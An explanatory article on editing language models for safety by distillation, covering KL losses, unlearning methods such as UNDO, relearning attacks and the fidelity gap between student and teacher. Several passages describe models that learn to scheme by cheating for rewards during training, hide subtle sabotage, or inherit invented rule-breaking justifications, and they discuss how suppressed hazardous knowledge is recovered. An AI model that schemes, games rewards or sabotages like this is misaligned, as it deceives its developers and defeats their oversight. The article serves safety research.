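# Side effects of safety changes made by distillation: how faithfully an edited copy keeps a model's other behaviour

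## What it means to change a model by distilling it

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a program draws the next token from those probabilities. Distillation trains one such network, the student, to reproduce the behaviour of another, the teacher. Engineers have long used it to transfer a large model's abilities to a small one that costs less to run.

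Distillation can also be used to change a model. Suppose a chatbot (the original model) gives usable advice on culturing a dangerous virus. Its developer can produce an edited version (the teacher) that no longer gives the advice, then train a copy (the student) on the teacher's outputs. This kind of change, made after a model's main training, is called a safety patch. The difference the developer wants is the target change. Everything else the chatbot does, including its arithmetic, its tone and its refusals on unrelated subjects, is off-target behaviour, which the developer wants to keep the same. Any change in off-target behaviour between the original model and the student is called drift.

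### How a student copies a teacher

The plainest method needs only text. The developer puts a list of prompts to the teacher, collects the responses and gives them to the student as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which means further training on model answers. For a prompt $x$ and a response with tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, the training lowers the loss

$$-\sum_t \log S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

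where $S$ is the probability the student assigns to each token given everything before it. In other words, the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote. The Chinese company DeepSeek made small reasoning models this way, as *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) recounts, by fine-tuning existing Llama and Qwen models on about 800,000 samples from its much larger R1.

A written response records only the tokens that were sampled. If the teacher has an 84% probability of opening with "Sorry" and a 16% probability of opening with "Sure", each response shows only one of the two. A developer with access to the teacher's probabilities can train the student to match the probabilities of all possible tokens at every position. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) described these "soft targets" and reported that a small model typically cannot match them exactly.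 With enough samples, training on text alone aims at the same distribution, but with more noise.

In both methods, the student trains on text that another model wrote, but in use it has to continue its own. An early mistake can put it in a position that no training example covered, and later errors build on that mistake. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) cites an older result on imitation learning, which shows that in the worst case a small error rate $\epsilon$ at each step can lead to a total error on the order of $\epsilon T^2$ over $T$ steps. On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student write the response. The teacher then computes its own probabilities at every position of that response, and training moves the student towards them. *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, compares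 the older approach to watching a grandmaster play and the on-policy one to having a coach grade each of your moves.

### What the two losses penalise

The usual measure of mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is not symmetric, so there are two versions. Write $T(a)$ and $S(a)$ for the probabilities that teacher and student give to token $a$ at some position:

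$$\text{forward KL} = \sum_a T(a)\log\frac{T(a)}{S(a)}, \qquad \text{reverse KL} = \sum_a S(a)\log\frac{S(a)}{T(a)}.$$

Forward KL penalises the student for giving low probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher, while reverse KL penalises it for giving high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) points out that reverse KL does not account for teacher behaviour that the student never produces.

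For example, if the teacher opens with "Sure" 90% of the time and "Sorry" 10%, and the student does so 99% and 1% of the time, forward KL is about 0.14 and reverse KL about 0.07. If the student never opened with "Sorry", forward KL would be infinite, while reverse KL would still be only about 0.11. If the original percentages were swapped, so that the student said "Sorry" ten times as often as the teacher, the two KL values would swap too, and reverse KL would be the larger of the two.

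A student that matched its teacher perfectly would bring both forward and reverse KL to zero, so the choice between them matters only where the match is imperfect. Safety researchers often choose reverse KL. The reasoning in *PolicyAlign* (2026) is that a safe student need not cover every answer its teacher might give, but must not put probability on answers that break the policy. The drawback is that the student becomes narrower. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) varied the loss and the source of the text separately. For every teacher tried, forward KL made the student's choices more spread out and reverse KL made them less so. Changing the loss had two to three times as much effect as switching between teacher-written and student-written text. Rare habits are therefore especially at risk of drift, since reverse KL penalises the student so little for losing them.

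### Which weights change, and where they start

Fine-tuning can adjust every weight in the student or only a small add-on. The common add-on is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It leaves each original weight matrix $W$ frozen and trains two thin matrices $A$ and $B$, so that the model runs with

$$W' = W + \gamma BA,$$

where $\gamma$ is a fixed scaling factor. The rank, which is the width of the thin matrices, sets how much the add-on can hold. At rank 1, the add-on for an eight-billion-weight Llama model has about three million weights. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* found that LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets and falls behind once the data exceed its capacity.

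The evidence is mixed on whether training only a small add-on, as LoRA does, limits the damage to a model's other behaviour. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning after training on one task but more after several tasks in a row, as when a model is patched repeatedly. When Thinking Machines Lab trained a chat model on company documents, LoRA absorbed less of the new material than full fine-tuning did and still lost some of the model's ability to follow instructions.

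The student's starting weights matter at least as much. Most safety patches start from the original model's weights, so the student already has the original's off-target behaviour and training only has to preserve it. DeepSeek's small models started from Llama or Qwen weights, so any behaviour the training data didn't change came from those models and not from the teacher.

A student can also start from random weights. It then knows nothing and must learn everything from the teacher, at a cost closer to that of building a model than of patching one. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, accepted that cost because old weights can keep a latent capability, one that the model no longer shows but regains after brief further training. They also tried a middle course, in which the student starts from

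$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

the teacher's weights shrunk and mixed with random noise $N$ of scale $\beta$. At $\alpha = 0$ the student is a duplicate of the teacher. Raising $\alpha$ damages it more, and distillation has more to repair.

### Three ways of making the edit

A developer can suppress an unwanted behaviour in a teacher model, then distil that model into a fresh student. Lee and colleagues used a forget set, examples of what the model should lose, and a retain set, examples of what it should keep. One of their procedures, MaxEnt, trains the teacher towards uniform predictions on the forget set while maintaining its performance on the retain set. They then train the student to match the teacher's probabilities, under forward KL, on ordinary unlabelled text. Much of the method's appeal is that developers don't have to sort this text into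 safe and dangerous.

Another way is to leave the teacher unchanged and delete or rewrite its bad responses. In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) train only on responses that a guard model, a classifier for unsafe answers, labels safe. *Imprinting* (2026) keeps only correct answers to science and mathematics questions, so that the training data contain no harmful requests or refusals. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) filters by keyword and then has a language model audit the rest, but its students still pick up the teacher's destructive habit.

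If the guard accepts a share $\alpha$ of the model's responses to a prompt, filtering out the rest changes the rate of any behaviour among the training examples by at most $1-\alpha$, or two percentage points at 98% acceptance. This limit does not cover how well the student imitates those examples, which the theoretical analysis in *ThinkSafe* treats separately.

In the third technique, the developer puts safety instructions before each request, has the teacher answer with them, and trains the student to give the same answers without them. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) introduced this as context distillation, with the loss $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X))$, where $C$ is the prompt, $p_0$ the original model and $p_\theta$ the student. The teacher and student can start as the same network, with the prompt as the only difference between them.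 Deliberative alignment is a similar method for models that reason before they answer. As *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes it, the teacher is given the safety policy to reason with, and the developer removes the policy before assembling the training set.

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, gives an early example of side effects. Meta distilled the effect of prompts such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" into the models. When it applied this procedure to harmless requests, answers got worse and false refusals increased. Meta therefore used it only on adversarial prompts, and even there kept a distilled answer only when a separate scoring model rated it higher than the original.

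Distilling a prompt into a model can also make the model less accurate when the prompt is used again. The loss only constrains how the student behaves without the prompt. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Returns*, put the prompt back after distillation in 14 combinations of model and task, ranging from medical questions to puzzle games. Accuracy fell in eight of them, and the student often got questions wrong that it had answered correctly without the prompt. A company that distils its safety prompt and then leaves it in place as a precaution could have the same problem.

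### Drift from the edit and drift from the copying

Each of these procedures has two steps, and either can cause drift. Editing the original model to make the teacher can change more than the developer intended. Training the student to copy the teacher can then lose or distort some of the teacher's behaviour. A student's fidelity is how closely its outputs agree with the teacher's. Low fidelity means that copying has caused drift, even if the edit changed only what the developer intended.

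Suppose we test the patch against virus-culturing advice on an off-target prompt that asks for a phishing email. The original model refuses 90% of the time, the teacher 84% and the student 75%. Of the 15-point drift, six points come from the edit (90 to 84) and nine from the copying (84 to 75). A developer who tests only the original and the student can see the 15-point drop but can't tell which step to repair, or that a gentler edit could recover at most six points.

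The two changes can also cancel. If the original model refuses 90% of the time, the teacher 84% and the student 90%, the student matches the original exactly on this prompt, even though each step moved the rate by six points. The errors may not offset each other on the next prompt. Separating them requires measuring the teacher on the same prompts as well. This is easy when the teacher is a prompted copy. When the edit is a filter, no single model represents the edited behaviour, so the rate has to be calculated from the responses that passed the filter. The subtraction also works only for rates, because KL divergences do not add up from one step to the next.

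Some experiments separate the effects of copying from those of the edit. Thinking Machines Lab sampled responses from Qwen3-32B, a model from Alibaba, and fine-tuned the same model on them without any edit. Its score on an instruction-following test still fell at every practical learning rate. The company suggests that each finite batch of samples differs a little from the model's true distribution, and that the resulting small updates accumulate. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared two methods of distilling a prompt for classifying hateful content from a teacher into a smaller student, and checked accuracy on unrelated medical questions. The student scored about four points higher after on-policy distillation with reverse KL than after training on the teacher's text with forward KL. Both methods used the same teacher and prompt,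 so the edit cannot explain the gap.

More often the steps compound. In *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave an image-and-text model a written set of safety principles, called a "constitution", and distilled its behaviour into a student that did not receive the principles. The constitution made the teacher's answers shorter, more cautious and less varied, so the edit itself caused drift. Reverse KL then pushed the student further in the same direction. When asked how circuses train elephants, the original model explained the methods and the objections to them, while the student began by declining to help. In head-to-head comparisons with the original, where 50% means the two are equal, the student won 65% on safety and 25% on helpfulness. Adding some forward KL brought helpfulness back to 46% but reduced safety to 51%, leaving the student almost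 no safer than the original by this measure. These comparisons score the students and not the prompted teacher, so they do not show how much of the lost helpfulness came from each step.

Researchers hold four views of such edits. The first is that distillation gives a clean edited copy, because the student learns only from behaviour that survives in the teacher's outputs. The second is that the copy never fully matches its teacher, so copying adds some drift to every patch. Researchers who hold the third view worry less about lost behaviour than about unintended traits, which they say the copy can inherit even through data unrelated to those traits. The fourth is that careful training keeps drift acceptably small. They disagree about whether filtering or a different starting model can keep unwanted traits out of the copy, whether tests can show that nothing else changed, and whether a developer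 must test a patched copy as a new model.

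## The view that distillation gives a clean edited copy

Machine unlearning means training a model to lose a skill or a body of knowledge. Too often this only hides the skill, and brief further training brings it back. Lee and colleagues argue that distillation solves this problem, because a student with fresh weights can learn only what its teacher displays. They compare the teacher to someone who knows algebra but pretends not to, and whose pupils therefore learn none.

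On this view, distillation produces a copy that lacks the original model's hidden skills but keeps everything else. The experiments support the claim that hidden skills are lost much better than the claim that everything else is kept.

### Matching a model that never learned the skill

Lee and colleagues built small models in which the skill to keep and the skill to remove were easy to tell apart. For the language setting, they trained a 100-million-parameter model, based on the architecture of Google's Gemma 2, on a billion tokens each of English and Korean web text. They used English as the retain set and Korean as the forget set. For the arithmetic setting, they trained a 300-million-parameter model on a mix of simple sums, word problems and English text, aiming to keep addition and subtraction and remove multiplication and division.

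In each setting they also trained what they call an oracle, a model of the same design that never saw the forget set. An oracle is the best result unlearning could achieve. A developer who had one would release it, but in an experiment it can serve as a perfect teacher.

Two students then learned to match the oracle's probabilities under forward KL, one starting from the original model's weights and the other from random weights. The training text included Korean (or multiplication and division), so both students had to match the oracle where it performed poorly as well as where it performed well. The KL divergence fell close to zero for both, so judging by outputs alone, either student could be mistaken for a model that had never been trained on the forget set.

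To test relearning, Lee and colleagues trained each model on the forget set for 500 steps, using about eight million tokens of Korean or two million of arithmetic. They repeated this at ten learning rates and counted the attacker's best result at each point. The student built on the original model's weights recovered the lost skill quickly, while the student that started from random weights relearned about as slowly as the oracle. This difference held at every learning rate. Distillation can at best make relearning slow. Even the arithmetic oracle reached about 50% accuracy on multiplication and division under this attack, because 500 steps of practice will teach some multiplication to a model that has never seen any.

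### Why equal outputs can hide unequal weights

Many different settings of a network's weights produce the same outputs, and further training starts from the weights. A toy case shows why that matters. Suppose one part of a network computes useful features $h(x)$ of a Korean sentence $x$, and a single weight $g$ passes them on, so that they contribute

$$g \cdot h(x)$$

to the output. To imitate a model that knows no Korean, training only has to push $g$ to zero. The features are still there, but they no longer affect anything. The derivative of the contribution with respect to $g$ is $h(x)$ itself, so as soon as Korean text returns, $g$ gets a strong and well-informed push back up. A few steps are enough. In a student that started from random weights, $h(x)$ is noise, because nothing in its training ever rewarded building those features. Relearning has to build them first.

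Real networks have no single gate of this kind, and the experiment measured the speed of relearning but did not trace its cause in the weights. Bruce Lee, the paper's first author, gives a similar explanation, that the easiest path for the training algorithm is to reconnect a structure that was never removed, but he says he has no formal argument that this must be true.

This result is a problem for safety patches, because most of them start from the original model's weights. A student that started from those weights copied a perfect teacher's behaviour almost perfectly but still kept the latent capability. The claim that distillation gives a clean copy therefore applies only to students that start with fresh or badly damaged weights. A developer can't tell from outputs alone whether a given student is a clean copy.

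### Three ways to suppress a skill

Without an oracle, a developer has to make the teacher by suppressing the skill in the original model. Lee and colleagues tried three methods, each with a training loss that adds a term for forgetting the skill to a term for keeping the model's other abilities.

Gradient Difference, or GradDiff, uses the ordinary prediction loss for both:

$$\mathcal{L} = -L_{\text{forget}} + L_{\text{retain}}.$$

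The minus sign rewards the model for predicting the forget set badly, with no limit on how badly. The loss on Korean text rose from about 3.5 to more than 30 at every learning rate tested. A model that gave equal probability to each of the roughly 256,000 tokens in Gemma's vocabulary would have a loss of about 12.5, so GradDiff had made the model give the correct tokens far less probability than uniform guessing would.

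MaxEnt trains the model to guess uniformly by replacing the first term with the KL divergence from a uniform distribution. The loss on Korean rose to 12.4, almost exactly the value for uniform guessing, while the loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99.

The last method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), pushes the model's internal activations at chosen layers towards a random direction on the forget set and keeps them close to the original model's on the retain set. In these small models, RMU was the least precise of the three methods, and even the lowest learning rate raised the English loss from 4.94 to 5.46.

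The arithmetic results show how much drift the edit alone can cause. The original model got 87.5% of additions and subtractions right and almost as many multiplications and divisions. MaxEnt cut accuracy on multiplication and division, the skills the model was supposed to forget, to 1.3%, but it also lowered accuracy on addition and subtraction to 79.5%. RMU lowered addition and subtraction further, to about 62%, and left multiplication and division at 6.8%.

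Lee and colleagues then distilled each of these teachers into a randomly initialised student of the same design, using the unlabelled text on which the original had trained. With all three methods, the student relearned more slowly than its teacher, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen the forget set. RMU on arithmetic gave the weakest result, which they attributed to the poor teacher. Suppression needed labelled examples amounting to less than 0.01% of the training data, whereas a developer who filtered the data and retrained would have to label all of it.

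A suppressed ability can also remain easy to recover after distillation, even when the teacher's behaviour no longer shows it. In a side experiment, the same researchers suppressed a small story-writing model's ability to tell children's stories about trees, then distilled the model into a small student. The student relearned the ability easily. They attribute this to the teacher's probabilities, which can carry information about a skill that its visible behaviour no longer shows. This limits the algebra comparison, because a student trained to match probabilities receives far more information than a pupil who only hears the teacher talk.

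### UNDO: paying for part of the robustness

In these experiments, a student that started from random weights took as many training steps as the original model. Lee and colleagues propose a compromise that needs less compute, called Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs (UNDO).

1. Suppress the unwanted skill in the original model, for example with MaxEnt. The result is the teacher.
2. Copy the teacher and damage the copy: multiply its weights by $1-\alpha$ and add the noise $\alpha\beta N$.
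3. Distil the undamaged teacher into the damaged copy until the copy reaches 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set, or has gone through the pretraining data once.

Here $N$ is random noise of the size used to initialize a new network. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, each weight is scaled to 40% of its old value, and $0.06N$ is added to the matrix. With both at 1, noise replaces the old weights entirely. In practice, nearly all of the effect comes from $\alpha$. Changing $\beta$ made little difference in most runs, and shrinking the weights without adding noise could also be effective.

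Lee and colleagues measured robustness on a scale where 0 is the result of suppression alone and 1 is the result of retraining on filtered data. In the language setting, robustness rose roughly linearly with the compute used, and even $\alpha = 0.2$ slowed relearning noticeably. In arithmetic, $\alpha$ had little effect below 0.55. At $\alpha = 0.6$, the students had to train on about 35% of the pretraining text for language and 20% for arithmetic. The researchers report that UNDO at its strongest setting was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60–80% of the compute.

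The paper also compared UNDO with earlier methods meant to resist relearning. Sharpness-Aware Minimization looks for weights that can be changed slightly without much effect on the model's outputs. RepNoise injects noise into the model's internal representations of the forget set. Both deteriorated badly as the attack went on, while UNDO held up much better.

One critic, in a public exchange with Lee and colleagues, called the trade-off between compute and robustness "brutally expensive" because about 30% of the compute needed to train from scratch gave only half of the available robustness, when one might have hoped for nearly all of it at 1%. They replied that their attacker was unusually strong, that a company would probably have more efficient ways to distil, and that no such trade-off had existed before. The critic accepted some of this but still thought few developers would spend half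 the compute of a retraining, though he agreed that a run at 10% could be a useful trial before a full distillation. Another reader wondered why full distillation had taken as much compute as retraining, since he would have expected about a tenth. This is partly because Lee and colleagues deliberately gave the student as many training steps as the original model, rather than looking for the smallest number that would do.

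### What stayed the same

For a safety patch, keeping wanted behaviour matters as much as removing unwanted behaviour. The evidence that wanted behaviour survived is the loss on English text, accuracy on addition and subtraction and, for a larger model, the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and professional subjects.

In the UNDO runs on small models, training was set to stop when the student reached 95% of the teacher's performance, so the 95% figure doesn't show how good a copy can be. The edit had also already weakened the teacher. In the arithmetic setting the teacher scored 79.5%, so a student could stop at 75.5%, compared with 87.5% for the original model. Eight of those twelve lost points would come from the edit and four from the copying. In the language setting, if the rule allows a loss 5% above the teacher's 4.99, the student could stop while giving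 the correct next token about 22% less probability than the teacher, on a geometric average. That would be a serious regression in a commercial model. Longer training would presumably remove some of it, but these runs were not designed to show how much.

The most realistic test used Gemma-2-2B, a public model with about two billion weights. The forget set covered biology or hacking, and knowledge of it was scored on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of questions on topics that would help someone build weapons or attack computers. Lee and colleagues ran UNDO with $\alpha = 0.25$ and no noise, then tried seven kinds of relearning attack. UNDO made the knowledge harder to recover in every configuration, but the copies scored 4.88% lower on MMLU on average. Other unlearning methods offered about as good a trade-off between robustness and retained ability, whereas UNDO had a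 clear lead in the small models.

Stronger damage was much worse. In a separate comparison, the researchers raised $\alpha$ and measured MMLU after distillation:

| Damage to the weights ($\alpha$) | MMLU accuracy after distillation |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 0.55 |
| 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 0.35 | 0.37 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 |

MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would give a score of 0.25. The setting that worked so well in the small models therefore left Gemma doing no better than guessing on this exam.

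Lee and colleagues attribute the problem to too little training. They distilled on 300 million tokens, 0.015% of the size of Gemma's two-trillion-token training corpus, and they expect that a company with the full corpus and more compute would avoid it. This is plausible, since the small models did recover. But if repairing Gemma took the same share of its training corpus as the small language model needed, 35%, it would take 700 billion tokens, more than two thousand times what they used. Until someone tries this, the case for a clean copy of a useful model is extrapolated from models that could do very little.

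The tests were also narrow. The Gemma-2-2B used in this experiment was a base model, which had not yet been trained to act as a chatbot. It had no settled tone or refusal policy to preserve, and nobody measured either. When a reader asked whether an aligned teacher would produce an aligned student, one author replied that the results "weakly suggest" it would for outward behaviour, such as resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards), but was less sure about hidden goals.

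### Whether the method is only filtering by another name

The critic who complained about the cost also doubted that suppression added anything. As he understood it, a teacher edited with RMU roughly produces noise when the text looks harmful and otherwise behaves as before. Distilling it would then be much like using it as a classifier to screen the training text. A developer could instead train an ordinary classifier on a few labelled examples and use it to determine, token by token, whether the student should copy the original model or learn noise. Needing few labels would not be a special advantage of unlearning, because the classifier would need few as well.

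The best reply in the paper was that an unedited teacher leaks information that the filter removed from the text. Suppose a company has data centres in two towns and the developer wants the student to know about only one. A filter removes every sentence that reveals the other site, but keeps a harmless sentence saying that the company's data centre is in the permitted town. When the unedited teacher reaches the town's name in that sentence, it gives high probability to both towns, and a student that matches its probabilities learns both. Editing the teacher first is supposed to prevent this. In a preliminary trial with children's stories, filtering the text and then distilling from an unedited teacher did not work, although it did better in the English and Korean setting.

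The critic wasn't persuaded that RMU avoids the problem. He argued that if the edited teacher fails to recognise a passage as harmful, it will leak whatever the original would have leaked. He was only about 60% confident in this. One author guessed that small differences in probability on harmless text were "quite important", but said they had not run the experiment that would settle the question.

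If the author is right, small differences on harmless text would explain why an edited teacher works better than a filter, but they could also pass unwanted traits to the student. Research on subliminal learning examines that possibility.

### Whether a cheaper method could do the same

Lee later drew a harsher conclusion about unlearning in general. He argued that a network learns weights that help with prediction, and that the same weights support many behaviours at once. To remove one skill robustly, a developer has to rebuild the shared structure behind it, and the work should grow with the amount of structure that must change. He suspects that no method applied after training that takes little work will withstand a determined attacker, at least until large models become sparse and interpretable enough for someone to find the right parts. On his account, damaging the weights is necessary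 but does not guarantee robust removal, and someone still has to restore the wanted behaviour and test whether the unwanted skill returns. He allows that plain suppression may be good enough where the threat is weaker.

Later work gives him some support. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes suppressed material coming back even when the new training data do not contain it. In one case, a model that had been made to forget a passage from a Harry Potter novel reproduced it after fine-tuning on general descriptions of the characters. In another, fine-tuning on unrelated subjects such as chemistry restored a model's answers to business questions. One would expect this if the skills share weights.

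Other results suggest that Lee is too pessimistic about methods that do not retrain a model from scratch. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) tests one such method, an add-on called MCU, which uses the minor components of a model's internal representations, the directions in which they vary least. Adding MCU to RMU and to another unlearning method lowered the accuracy that attackers could regain on WMDP's biology and hacking questions. MMLU scores stayed about the same as without the add-on, or improved. These results are hard to reconcile with a strict version of Lee's argument. They do not refute his claim, which is about complete removal in the face of a determined attacker, because attackers still regained some accuracy.

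### Distilling away bad intentions

The same idea might work on a model's goals. In *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* (2025), published by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt imagines a developer whose powerful model may be seriously misaligned, meaning that it pursues ends the developer does not want. The developer trains a weaker model, which is probably not misaligned, on records of the powerful model at work, hoping to pass on the abilities without the goals.

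Greenblatt's central case concerns reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. Suppose the model often earned its rewards by cheating, and this taught it to scheme, that is, to work against its developers while appearing to cooperate. The developer could not easily have removed the cheating during that training, because the model was also learning useful things from the same attempts. But once the model is capable, the developer can have it produce examples on any subject, throw out the ones that contain cheating, and train the earlier base model on the rest. Greenblatt thinks this would take far less compute than the original reinforcement learning. He is less sure about pretraining, and doubts that anyone could reproduce a base model as good as OpenAI's GPT-4.5 with a fifth of the compute.

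Unlike Lee and colleagues, Greenblatt starts the student from the original base model, so the student keeps everything learned in pretraining, including any dangerous knowledge. The method could at best remove what later training added. For dangerous knowledge, he too points to students that start from random weights or from a weaker model.

Greenblatt sees several ways the plan could fail. The examples might contain sabotage too subtle for any reviewer to notice. Harmless examples might still reveal enough about the powerful model for the student to end up with a similar internal structure and similar goals. Or capable models might tend to become schemers however they are trained, in which case he considers the situation close to hopeless. To detect subtle sabotage, he suggests questioning the student during training, since it may understand what is wrong with the examples before it becomes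 a schemer that would lie about them. Overall, he rates such techniques "mildly to moderately promising".

In 2026 Redwood Research argued that distillation is worth trying even though a teacher's misalignment might pass to the student, because either result could work against a misaligned model. The developers may get a student whose misalignment is easier to demonstrate or, if the misalignment does not pass on, a capable and harmless replacement. One reader asked whether an aligned teacher could produce a misaligned student by accident, in which case a misaligned student would be weak evidence about its teacher. The reply was that this seems "pretty unlikely". The argument depends on that judgement and on the developers being able to tell which kind of student they have. A student that inherited a weak or rarely expressed form of the misalignment could be mistaken for the harmless replacement.

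Two experiments from 2026 had different results on whether a teacher's traits stay behind in distillation. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, a study by the American company CTGT, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) used DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model, as a teacher of financial reasoning. On 76 pairs of questions, DeepSeek scored 45 points higher for censorship on subjects sensitive in China than on matched controls. Its students got better at financial reasoning and were no more censored than the American model they started from, which is the result to expect if the clean-copy view is right. The financial gain is weaker evidence that abilities transfer than it looks, because a model trained on its own outputs reached the same financial score. The students may have learned little that was specific to DeepSeek, good or bad.

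Koghuashvili (2026), in *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, trained students on the reasoning and answers of a teacher that favours gambles and sometimes invents justifications for breaking a rule against them. The students picked up the habit. This happened with models from three families, Qwen, Gemma and Llama, so it did not depend on the student sharing the teacher's starting weights. It could happen even when the training examples were dilemmas in which either choice was allowed. Unlike the teachers in Lee's experiments, this one had not been trained to hide the trait, and its written reasoning may have displayed the habit even where no rule applied. The result is therefore compatible with the claim that students learn only what teachers show. But it is a problem for Greenblatt's plan, because a filter for broken rules would have removed nothing from the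 examples where either choice was allowed.

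## The view that the copy never fully matches its teacher

A student may learn nothing harmful from its teacher and still fail to copy everything it should. Researchers who stress the fidelity gap, the disagreement with the teacher that remains after training, expect distillation to add some drift to every patch, however precise the edit was. Their evidence came first from image classifiers and later from language models as well. It is strong for students that start from random weights and weaker for those that start close to the teacher, as in most safety patches.

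### Students that could have matched and did not

In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) separated fidelity from generalisation (how often a student gets new examples right). Earlier work had tended to conflate the two. They measured fidelity by top-1 agreement, the share of test images on which the student and teacher rank the same label first, and by the average KL divergence between their probabilities.

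Much of their work used self-distillation, where the student has the same design as the teacher. Such a student can match its teacher perfectly, because it would do so if it had the teacher's weights.

In an easy case, the student almost matched its teacher. The teacher, a small network trained on only 200 examples to read handwritten digits, was right about 85% of the time. After training on several hundred thousand images of handwritten characters, the student agreed with the teacher on more than 99% of test images, so it must have copied most of the teacher's mistakes.

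In the harder case, Stanton and colleagues used ResNet-56, a 56-layer network, and CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. They enlarged the student's training data with synthetic images. As they added more, the student's agreement with its teacher rose but stayed below 80%, and its accuracy on the test photographs fell. With little data the student had been more accurate than its teacher, which it could only be by differing from it, and it lost that advantage as the match improved.

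Even these agreement figures overstate how closely the students copied their teacher, because two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time must agree at least 80% of the time. To account for this, Stanton and colleagues also trained students on a different teacher and compared them with the first teacher. These students often agreed with the first teacher almost as much as its own students did.

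### Why the match fails

The student's limited size is not the main cause of the mismatch, because the mismatch persists in self-distillation, where the student has the same architecture as its teacher. Stanton and colleagues also tried students deeper than the networks that made up the teacher, but doubling the depth raised agreement by only two or three points.

Too little data was a more likely explanation for the mismatch. The researchers distilled a teacher made of five networks and expanded the training set by rotating images, changing their colours or blending two into one. The best method reached 86% agreement with the teacher, against 84.5% for ordinary crops and flips. Adding random noise or unrelated pictures lowered agreement.

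Students may match their teacher poorly because they are distilled on the teacher's own training images. The teacher's predictions on those images are extremely confident, so they may reveal little about how it behaves on others. Stanton and colleagues split CIFAR-100 in half, trained the teachers on one half, and distilled students on either half or both. Students distilled only on the other half matched the teacher better than students distilled only on the teacher's half, but they were less accurate. The best agreement was again about 85%.

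The paper attributes most of the mismatch to the remaining explanation, that training failed to fit the student to its teacher. With 50,000 synthetic images added, the ResNet-56 student agreed with its teacher on only 95% of the images used to train it. With the heaviest distortions, agreement on the training images dropped to 60%. More varied data give the student more information about what the teacher does on unseen images, but they also make the training set harder to fit.

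Training longer helped only a little. A smaller network, ResNet-20, matched its teacher's predictions on 79% of its training images after 300 passes through the data and on 83.3% after 5,000, about ten times the usual number. A different training algorithm did worse.

What did close the gap was a better starting point. Stanton and colleagues mixed the teacher's final weights $\theta_t$ with random weights $\theta_r$ and started the student from

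$$\theta_s = \lambda\theta_t + (1-\lambda)\theta_r.$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.25 or below, training settled on a poor solution. At 0.375 and above, the student's agreement with the teacher on the training images jumped to almost 100%. Starting the student from the teacher's initial weights made no difference, with test agreement at 77.1% compared with 77.2% for random weights.

This fidelity gap conflicts with the clean-copy view, because a student should start far from the teacher's weights to lose hidden skills but close to them to preserve everything else. UNDO, the damage-and-repair method of Lee and colleagues, kept 40% of each weight at $\alpha = 0.6$, just above the point at which the ResNet students began to match their teacher. The networks and the noise were different, so this may be a coincidence, but it suggests that a student could be damaged enough to resist relearning and still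 be close enough to recover its teacher's behaviour.

Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) later tested whether far more data would let a student fully match its teacher. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, they used a synthetic collection of about six million images to give students up to 20 times as much data as their teachers had seen. The gap between student-teacher agreement on training images and on test images shrank roughly with the square root of the amount of data, so four times the data halved it. But the two figures met below 100%, even for students larger than their teachers. Lanzillotta and colleagues warn that they had not tuned the training settings for these runs, so the exact value means little.

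### The gap in language models

The closest text counterpart to Stanton's experiment uses a very small model. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, trained more than 4,000 models on images, audio and text. Their text teacher, Nano-GPT, predicts the next character in Shakespeare. As a control, they trained a second model without a teacher, using the same starting weights and the same text in a different order. Its top prediction for the next character differed from Nano-GPT's 24.6% of the time. A student with the same design, trained mainly on Nano-GPT's probabilities, still differed 18.2% of the time. Distillation therefore removed only about a quarter of the disagreement between separately trained models.

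That figure probably overstates the problem for a patch, because a tenth of the weight in the student's loss went to matching the real text rather than the teacher. Mason-Williams and colleagues also found that, compared with the best control, agreement with the teacher rose by up to 10 points where the teacher was wrong and by just over two where it was right. Some imbalance is to be expected, since two competent models already agree on most of what they get right, but it helps explain how Stanton's students could become more faithful and less accurate at the same time.

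Researchers studying larger language models have mostly tested whether a student's score is a reliable measure of its fidelity to the teacher. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled Qwen and Llama models into students of 0.5 to 7 billion weights and tested them on 19 tasks. They measured how often student and teacher gave the same final answer and how much their written reasoning overlapped. Distillation improved the smallest students' average scores by up to about 10%.

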